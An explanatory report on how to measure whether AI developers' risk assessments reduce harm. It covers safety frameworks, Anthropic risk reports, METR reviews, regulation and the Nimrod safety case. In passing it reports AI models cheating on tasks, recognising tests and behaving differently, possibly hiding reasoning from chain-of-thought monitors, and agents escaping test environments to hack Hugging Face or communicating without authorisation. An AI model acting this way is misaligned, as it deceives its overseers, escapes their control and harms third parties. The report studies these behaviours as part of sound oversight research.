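# Measuring whether AI developers' risk assessments reduce harm

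## What developers' risk assessments are and how they could reduce harm

Frontier AI developers are the companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, many of them have published documents on the severe harms their models could cause or help others cause, such as biological attacks, large cyberattacks and AI systems working against the people who run them. A risk assessment is a developer's process for judging how much harm its models could cause, together with the resulting documents.

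Staff read the assessments, boards receive them, some regulators now require parts of them, and the public can look up most of the text. An assessment may satisfy all of these groups without making anything safer, because it reduces harm only if someone learns something from it and then acts differently.

### The documents and who approves them

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and responding to severe risks. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. The developer commits to adding stronger safeguards or stopping if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability set in advance. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as a filter, an access limit or a security control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies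 that published or updated a framework in 2025.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. California, New York and the European Union drew on company frameworks when they wrote their rules, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a further framework to explain how its practices line up with the Californian and European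 requirements.

A system card accompanies the release of a single model and reports how the developer trained and tested it and what limits the developer found. Its readers include customers, researchers and journalists. In its recent *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic bases its judgement partly on Opus 5 being no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether to approve the release.

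A risk report is broader and states a developer's current level of risk across all its models and safeguards, with the evidence for that level. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. In-house specialists assess the risk and draft the report, and other staff check it for weak methods and gaps. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it, and they make the final decision on whether it is adequate and on any deployment that follows. The board and the Trust normally receive the report after that decision. They must approve it themselves only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rival systems pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic kept this order in the July 2026 version of its policy and also gave the Trust a vote on the choice of outside reviewers.

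A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases are usually modelled on those in aviation and nuclear power. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as something the company was still working towards. By mid-November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes OpenAI had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before its release to the public. The Safety Advisory Group may review these judgements, under the board committee's oversight.

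### One risk report in detail

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the company's first under its current policy. For each of four risks, it presents a threat model (an account of how the harm would occur), then the model's capabilities, the safeguards, and an overall rating. Most of the analysis concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

| Risk | Threat model | Capabilities | Safeguards | Overall rating |
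|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Heavy use inside Anthropic; no dangerous, coherent goals, in the company's view | Internal monitoring, security controls, audits for dangerous goals | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Models speed up research enough to upset the balance of power or create new AI risks | Good at long software tasks; far from automating research fully | Monitoring of research ability, checks for dangerous goals | Very low |
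| Known chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain a weapon | High knowledge of biology and chemistry | Filters, jailbreak hunting, vetting of users, protection against theft | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams make something far worse than past catastrophes | Not yet able to give such teams real help | Monitoring of capabilities | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

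The row on known weapons has the most evidence. In a controlled trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A group with the internet but no Claude scored 25% on a detailed marking scheme. A group using Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, give or take 13 points, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold on this test for its stricter protections was 2.8 times, and every participant still made critical errors. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the newer Opus 4.6 because it applies the stricter protections to every model that capable and saves its expensive trials for weaker models when it is unsure whether they need those protections.

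Those protections include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that read an exchange as it happens and block dangerous answers. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a trick that defeats the classifiers across a whole subject. Some customers get access without the classifiers after manual vetting. One life sciences company may have up to 10,000 such exemptions.

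To turn this evidence into a rating, Anthropic has to make assumptions about attackers. It expects that a non-expert would need months of work and dozens of queries, so a trick that works once or twice would not be much use. The company admits that it cannot be confident of this, and that it finds it hard to tell from test scores how much a model would help a real attacker. The final step, from the evidence to the words "very low but not negligible", is a judgement without a number, which makes it difficult to show later that it was wrong. The company does revise its ratings, though. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

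### From a finding to less harm

For an assessment to reduce harm in the most direct way, five things have to happen in order:

1. **Discovery:** the assessors find something that the people in charge did not know.
2. **Delivery:** the finding reaches someone with the power to act on it, in time.
3. **Decision:** that person decides something different from what they had planned.
4. **Safeguard:** engineers build what the decision called for, and it works.
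5. **Outcome:** less harm follows.

In an invented example, a developer plans to release a model on 1 June that is good at laboratory chemistry. A filter blocks dangerous requests, but it checks only typed text, and nobody has noticed that a photograph of a handwritten question gets past it. In April an assessor discovers this by submitting a photograph. She tells the head of product, who delays the release by three weeks while engineers extend the filter to images. In August a man who wants to poison a water supply submits a photograph of his notes, gets a refusal and gives up.

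Every step of that story can fail. The assessor might test only typed requests and miss the gap. The engineers might already know about it and be working on a fix, in which case her discovery adds nothing. She might find the gap but mention it only in an appendix, while the summary says "low risk". The head of product might read the whole assessment and release on 1 June regardless. The new filter might miss blurred photographs. Even if everything inside the company goes right, the poisoner might get his answer from another developer's model. That possibility is one reason the distinction between marginal and absolute risk in Anthropic's report matters. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's own systems add to the danger from everyone else's, and absolute risk is the danger if every developer had similar models and practices.

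Assessments can also reduce harm without finding a problem that then gets fixed. Engineers who know that an assessment is coming may close a safety gap before anyone looks for it. Anthropic describes something like this when it credits its policy with having been a "forcing function", a deadline that gets difficult safety work done. Publishing an assessment can also help other companies or lawmakers to act. Both routes are plausible, but they are harder to observe than a finding that leads to a fix, because the assessment itself may find nothing.

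An assessment can also do harm. Suppose the assessor tests typed requests thoroughly, the filter blocks all of them, and she rates the risk as very low. The head of product, who had planned to restrict the model to vetted customers, then drops that plan. This is false assurance, in which an assessment produces more confidence than the actual level of safety justifies. Current conditions make it easier for this to happen. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss flaws, especially when they have limited access or resources. They also report that models have become more likely to recognise a test and behave differently in it.

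Assessments also divert effort, since engineers who spend six weeks on a report can't spend that time on the filter. Anthropic had a similar problem with its own policy, which at first called for a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. Anthropic says in the policy's changelog that this schedule pushed teams towards frequent evaluations at the expense of more comprehensive work. It lengthened the interval to six months in 2024.

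### Effect means a difference from the counterfactual

The counterfactual is what people would have decided, or what would have happened, without the assessment. The effect of an assessment is the gap between that and what did happen:

effect = expected harm without the assessment − expected harm with it

A positive number means that the assessment reduced harm. Some made-up figures show how the number can be close to zero even when no single link is especially weak. If each of the five links has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five hold only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). If a complete chain removes 50 units of harm, the average benefit is 8.4 units. If false assurance adds 10 units of harm in each of the remaining 83% of cases, it adds an average of 8.3 units, which cancels almost all of the benefit.

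A before-and-after comparison does not give this number. Anthropic's February report lists changes to its biological safeguards since May 2025. For example, large organisations now get exemptions from the classifiers for individual employees instead of for the whole organisation. Anthropic has also cut back on offline monitoring, the later review of past exchanges, because it did not find the results actionable enough. The list cannot show whether Anthropic would have made the same changes without writing any assessment.

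An assessment that leaves a decision unchanged was not necessarily wasted, because the original plan may have been fine. It is fairer to measure the assessment process over many decisions, including the rare one where it catches something serious.

### Three questions that people merge

People who praise or criticise a risk report are usually judging whether its conclusion is true, whether the argument for that conclusion is sound, or whether the assessment changed anything. A report can do well on one of these and fail on another.

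The clearest real example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR, an independent evaluator, agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which is compatible with considerable risk. METR was persuaded instead by its own tests and by months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The review's findings don't show whether writing the section changed what Anthropic did.

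A careful argument can also fail to change any decision. Before the current series of risk reports, Anthropic wrote a *2025 pilot risk report* on Claude Opus 4, but said its policy did not yet depend on the exercise. The pilot may have taught the company how to write the later reports, which would count as an effect, though a slow one. A decision can also change while the level of risk remains uncertain. Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, even though the trial result had fallen short of the 2.8 mark. The company still reports significant uncertainty about how dangerous the model is.

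### What the International AI Safety Report concluded

Bengio and colleagues consider the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain, partly because few outsiders have checked whether companies follow them. Most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard external audit exists. What a framework achieves depends on how fully a company carries it out, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly. Other analysts have questioned whether the frameworks are clear and their thresholds robust. Unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, the frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk. The lack of incident reporting and monitoring also makes it hard to judge how much risk management practices in general reduce risk.

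Most of these reasons for uncertainty concern missing information and do not show that risk assessments are ineffective. The evidence in the review stops in December 2025. Since then, METR has slightly weakened one of the reasons by showing that an outside body can examine a risk report with access to some private material. But METR examined claims and arguments, and the yearly third-party review that Anthropic promises in its policy will focus, in the company's words, on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". More procedural reviews could show that developers keep their promises without showing that this reduces harm.

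Other kinds of evidence each bear on a different part of the chain. Approval by staff, boards and regulators is evidence of delivery, since it shows that an assessment reached people with power and that they were content with it. Outside review tests discovery by checking whether the assessors looked in the right places and whether their findings support their conclusions. Records of decisions over time are evidence about the decision link, provided that somebody wrote down the plan beforehand. Later events test whether the safeguards worked and whether the stated level of risk was about right. Accident records from older industries bear on the outcome itself, but they rely on an analogy between, say, an oil platform and a language model. Comparisons between assessment processes mostly test discovery, for instance by planting known flaws and counting how many each process finds. These comparisons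 include a counterfactual by design, because one group works without the process under test.

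## Approval by staff, boards and regulators

Approval is a judgement by staff, a board, a regulator or another stakeholder that an assessment is satisfactory. Developers already have to seek it, so recording it takes little extra work. Approval is weaker evidence of reduced harm if the same people would probably also have approved an assessment that made nobody safer. Developers rarely report how likely that was.

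### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one explanation over another. For approval, it is:

likelihood ratio = P(approval if the process is effective) ÷ P(approval if the process is ineffective)

P means probability, and an effective process is one that reduces expected harm. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, multiplying the odds before approval that the process is effective by this ratio gives the odds after approval.

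Suppose an observer thinks a process is 50% likely to be effective, and a board approves 95% of effective processes and 85% of ineffective ones. Approval is then about 1.12 times as likely for an effective process as for an ineffective one (0.95 ÷ 0.85), so it raises the observer's estimate to only about 53%. Out of 100 effective and 100 ineffective processes, the board would approve 95 and 85, so 95 of its 180 approvals (53%) would go to effective processes. If a stricter reviewer approved 90% of effective processes and 30% of ineffective ones, approval would be three times as likely for an effective process and would raise the same observer's estimate to 75%.

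The strict reviewer is slightly worse than the board at recognising effective processes. Its whole advantage comes from rejecting more of the ineffective ones, so the board's approval of a report is hard to interpret without knowing what the board rejects.

These percentages are invented. To estimate real ones, a researcher would need assessments whose quality had been established in some other way. An approver's approval rate is easier to obtain, and it limits how much an approval should raise an observer's confidence. The probability that an approved process is effective cannot exceed the probability before approval divided by the approval rate. If half the processes that reach a board are effective and the board approves 90% of what it sees, the limit is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 56%, even if every refusal is correct. If the board approves everything, the probability stays at 50%. Formal votes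 can make a board look more lenient than it is, because directors may reject three drafts before approving the fourth. A fair count would include those drafts.

Several approvals together are weaker evidence than they appear. Ten approvals, each with a ratio of 1.12, would have a combined ratio of about 3, the same as one approval from the strict reviewer, but only if each approver judged independently. Staff, directors and regulators mostly read the same report, which one team wrote from one set of tests, so if one of them misses an omission, the others probably will too.

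### Why weak assessments win approval

The people who write an assessment choose the tests, the threat models and the results that go into the summary. An approver can spot a mistake in the assessment much more easily than an omission. In the earlier invented example, where a photographed question got past a filter, an assessor who tried only typed requests would accurately report that the filter blocked them all. She would write the same report if the filter had no gap. An approver who sees only the report can't tell whether the gap exists, so the likelihood ratio for that flaw is 1.

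Asking for more information helps only if the developer supplies it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says OpenAI failed to do so even under subpoena. In September 2026 he opened a formal investigation into a July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta then sued, and The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted communications. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned a separate independent one. No court has tested the allegations. Company directors can question management, but they lack subpoena power and have to know what to ask.

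Many approvers also want the release to go ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, who shares the final decision on the company's risk reports, is also responsible for its revenue. Staff often own shares in their employer. A rating such as "very low but not negligible" depends heavily on judgement, and even honest people who hope to launch a product will tend to judge in favour of release.

Approvers also judge the document long before they see the outcome, if they ever see it. A board that accepts a "very low" rating for the risk of a catastrophe could be badly wrong for ten years without any event exposing the error, and each year without a catastrophe would seem to confirm the rating.

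### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod, a British maritime reconnaissance aircraft, entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. Its designers had put a duct carrying very hot air through a compartment where fuel could collect. The manufacturer added another hot duct in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment that could overflow in about 1989. For decades, fuel leaks could have started a fire that the crew had no way to put out.

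New regulations in 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases of its safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

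Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The completed safety case presented the aircraft as safe. The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how three organisations came to accept that conclusion.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. These included Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's representatives implied that the job was complete and deliberately did not mention how much they had left undone. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed the work off. QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of the reports.

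The ministry's team then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The safety case also did not address the lack of a fire suppression system there. Eleven years after the accident, in a speech to nuclear engineers titled *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the final sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody had involved the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, and very few of them knew that the safety case existed.

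In November 2004, before work on the safety case ended, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". But the people involved widely assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was safe anyway, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. They were also working through years of budget cuts. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious officers had once needed a good command of airworthiness, but that by 2004 they needed a good command of their budgets.

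On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled from a tanker during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew reported a fire warning in the bomb bay, and within another minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. They turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but contact ended about five minutes after the first warning. Shortly afterwards the pilot of another aircraft reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel that overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

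Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. This is fairly convincing, even allowing for hindsight, because the hazard was already on BAE's list and only needed a proper assessment. BAE accepted full responsibility for its failings and apologised in a *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. It is less clear that the safety case made things worse than having none, since the Nimrod had flown for decades without one and would presumably have kept flying. On that view, the safety case had almost no effect on harm, and the approvals hid this from everyone who relied on them.

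One accident isn't enough to estimate a likelihood ratio. Investigators also look hardest at safety cases that preceded a disaster and hold no inquiries into the ones that worked. The Nimrod accident shows only that a manufacturer, a customer and an independent adviser can all accept an assessment that misses a fatal hazard. But there is some evidence that the problem was wider. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen weaknesses of military safety cases in general, including audits that examined the process and neglected the substance. He also cites the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wants the ministry to keep them, write them in-house with the people who fly and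 maintain the aircraft, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody starts by assuming the aircraft is safe.

### What California and the EU check

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models more broadly, and developers of the riskiest ones can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. Under the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the underlying rules for new models in August 2026 and gains it for existing models in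 August 2027.

| What an authority can check | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the document exists | Published framework; published report with each new model; regular summaries of risk from internal use | Framework and Model Report sent to the AI Office |
| Whether the developer follows it | Penalties for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about compliance | Developer's own review of its adherence, at least yearly; records of key decisions on request |
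| What harm has occurred | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, followed by an analysis of causes |

SB 53 focuses on documents and whether companies follow them. A large developer must publish a framework for catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The Office must review incident reports, but the law only requires it to set up a confidential way to receive these summaries.

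California's law does not require any official to approve a model before its release, and it sets no maximum level of risk. A company that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the company writes the framework, so a company that commits to little can comply fully while its models remain dangerous.

The incident reports bring the state closer to learning about harm, but the definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone, the event counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised or the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

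The EU Code gives the AI Office much more information. Before putting a model on the market, a developer that has signed the Code normally sends the office a Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. In it, the developer must justify the claim that the risks are acceptable and state what would undermine that justification. The report must also include all relevant test results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. An expert at the AI Office could read those samples and disagree with the developer's interpretation, which would be hard to do from a summary.

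The developer still defines acceptable risk and decides whether its model meets that definition. The Code's chapter by Samwald and colleagues bars the developer from proceeding if it judges the risk unacceptable, but does not require it to get the AI Office's permission before going ahead. The Code also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. When the Code was new, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that the chapter would improve safety meaningfully if enough developers adopted it. CSET also said that the chapter went far beyond industry practice at the time.

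The Code requires the Model Report to describe how the developer decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. This description could show that an assessment changed the decision. But the developer writes it, and the Code does not require the developer to record what it had planned to do before the assessment. Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires an authority to compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the assessment.

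California has also acted directly on an event. In November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under public nuisance and unfair competition laws, which apply to any business, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. He is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), and wants the court to require secure test environments and monitoring. If he wins, the order could reduce harm whatever the quality of OpenAI's documents, though it would come well after the attack.

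### When approval is informative

Approval can still be useful evidence. In the example, the strict reviewer's approval raised belief from 50% to 75%. Real approvers can come closer to that standard if they have access to the evidence, the expertise to understand it, the power to refuse and a record of having refused.

Older industries have some approvers of this kind. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed practice in six British industries and found that regulators can typically withhold or withdraw permission to operate. The nuclear regulator has published detailed principles for judging a safety case. When Britain considered an American reactor design in the 1980s, a public inquiry based largely on the safety case took almost two years. But Sujan and colleagues also found that many sectors had only vague criteria for accepting a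 safety case, and that regulators struggled to find enough staff with the right knowledge. An authority with all the legal powers it needs can still approve nearly everything if nobody has time to read the safety cases.

One way developers can meet the EU Code's rules on responsibility is to put a senior executive who does not also run research or product development in charge of monitoring risk. That executive would be more independent because they would have less reason to want a particular answer, although the same company would still pay their salary.

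Of all the approvers, staff have the best access to information. They may know that a test was rushed or that engineers keep switching off a monitor, which an outsider could not learn from a report. The Nimrod's crews and engineers knew the aircraft better than the consultants did. In a letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar (2026) cites a more recent example. By OpenAI's account, in late May one of its internal teams noticed models communicating without authorisation, but nobody alerted those higher up to its significance. This was nearly two months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

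An employee who has seen a serious problem may therefore still tick "satisfied" on a survey if the form has no place to report it or a manager might see the answer. Anonymous surveys about specific faults should give a higher likelihood ratio than questions about overall satisfaction. The EU Code moves in this direction by counting two things as signs of a healthy culture: anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and reporting channels that lead to action. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel and bars retaliation, but these protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

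Favourable opinions from staff also need careful interpretation. In one study, offshore rig supervisors thought safety cases were necessary but not their most effective tool. METR found Anthropic's survey of its employees too weak to support the conclusion the company drew from it.

### When disapproval is uninformative

A refusal from a lenient approver is informative. The board in the example turns down 5% of effective processes and 15% of ineffective ones, so a refusal lowers the observer's belief that a process is effective from 50% to 25%, a far bigger change than its approval produced.

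Some critics object to almost everything. If a critic objects to 90% of effective processes and 95% of ineffective ones, an observer who gave a process a 50% chance of being effective would lower that only to 49% after an objection. Politicians, campaigners and rival companies may object for reasons that have little to do with whether a process works.

Casar's letter of 2 September 2026 is a useful case because it contains both a verdict and facts. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Casar asked about them in August, received a reply two weeks later and called it "insufficient". His main objections were that Anthropic had not released its logs and had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers over the past year.

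Those objections are weak evidence about Anthropic's safety process. A company might withhold logs to avoid embarrassment about a poor process, but one with an excellent process might also withhold them because they contain security details or because its lawyers expect a lawsuit. A congressman who had asked for the logs would probably complain in either case.

The facts that Casar takes from Anthropic's reply are stronger evidence. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and Casar saw nothing in the reply to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. A delay like that is much more likely if monitoring is poor than if it is good, and it would be equally strong evidence against Anthropic if Casar had praised the company's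 candour. But it is mainly evidence about how Anthropic monitored its tests, and only indirectly about whether its risk reports improve decisions.

Anthropic also told Casar that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. He replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this without the logs. His request is more useful than his verdict on this point, because an independent reviewer with the logs could check Anthropic's claim.

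## Outside grades and expert reviews

Some reviewers from outside a developer grade its published safety framework against a list of good practices. Others get access to private material and check whether the evidence in a particular risk report supports its conclusion. Both kinds of review can find faults that directors would miss if they read only the finished document. It is harder to tell whether the developer then acts differently.

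### Grades for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. The graders worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how AI companies manage risk. They made checklists from an existing proposal that adapts practices from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries to AI. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths from a biological attack.

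A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework never mentions the subject, 50% for decent coverage with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary coverage. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, two others checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Best company | Score for combining every company's best practices |
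|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing the process | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

These scores are low partly because the graders chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach, but the gaps are still informative. No company scored above 10% for having a process to find unknown kinds of risk, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

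Stelling and colleagues acknowledge limits in their method. They graded documents, so a careless company that makes detailed promises will score higher than a careful one that publishes little. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. The graders also checked whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works. A company can therefore earn marks for a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, or for promising an audit by people who lack the expertise to find problems.

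A high grade therefore shows that a company's text matches the criteria. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, and the graders disclose that SaferAI helped write its framework. People who know the criteria will naturally write a framework that meets them, so the grade doesn't have to reflect favouritism. Other graders use different criteria and get different results. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this grading, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope, since other graders also count things like safety research and model cards.

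Showing that a set of criteria tracks harm would require comparing the grades with outcomes. Twelve companies are too few for that, and the comparison would also be misleading because the two top scorers build some of the most capable models. They could have more serious incidents than Cohere, which came last with 8%, even if they managed risk far better. Stelling and colleagues suggest that bringing the median company up to 54% could make a substantial difference to safety, but they say this assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk, which a study of effectiveness would need to test.

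If grades start to matter to investors or regulators, companies will also have a reason to write for the graders. Changing "may" to "will" in a framework raises a company's score even if its practices stay the same. The stronger wording does carry some legal risk, because under California's SB 53 a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework.

### The pilot sabotage report

Expert reviewers can examine the evidence behind a published risk assessment. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage. Its reasons were that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic published the report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan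 Hubinger and an outside review by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about two months of work. METR received an unredacted draft, a draft of the internal review and some internal evidence. It also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken the abilities being tested. To check Anthropic's answers, METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen them. It completed only one interview before publication, and that employee's account broadly matched the checklist.

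One item on the checklist concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic's staff and monitoring systems check this reasoning for signs of deception. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked into it, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

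This is good evidence of discovery, because an outsider's follow-up question led Anthropic to find that it had an unreliable belief about its own training, on a point that mattered to its argument. The correction was also relevant to METR's main disagreement with Anthropic. METR thought that Opus 4 could be following bad aims by something like instinct, without ever stating them, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this. The concern slightly lowered METR's confidence, but METR considered such behaviour unlikely in a model with such limited abilities and agreed that the risk was very low.

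An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of which were not in the draft. METR had also advised Anthropic to avoid unnecessary training pressure on the chain of thought. It found Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising.

Comparing two reviews of the same report could in principle also help estimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count fish. If one reviewer finds 10 faults, another finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20. The two lists contain 14 different faults, so both reviewers missed about 6. The method is valid only if the reviewers work separately and all the faults are about equally easy to find. METR read the internal team's draft early on, which probably improved METR's review but rules out this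 calculation.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic sent METR a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March, draws on the unredacted report, a draft of another internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's largest objection concerned Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tests whether a model has harmful goals. Many of the tests put the model in an invented situation where a badly motivated model might misbehave. METR expected that the model could often tell the situation was artificial. Good behaviour would then be weak evidence unless Anthropic also measured how often the model noticed and how this affected its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. For example, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks,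 compared with 5 for the previous model, although the comparison is rough because the two sets of tests differed.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could *not* do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for this evidence, and METR focused on that survey in its next review.

Anthropic gave METR some of the most useful information in private messages. It had scanned its training environments for rewards that might encourage a model to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that staff had then done a basic check of those. It also disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried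 that other experiments in the report contained errors nobody had caught.

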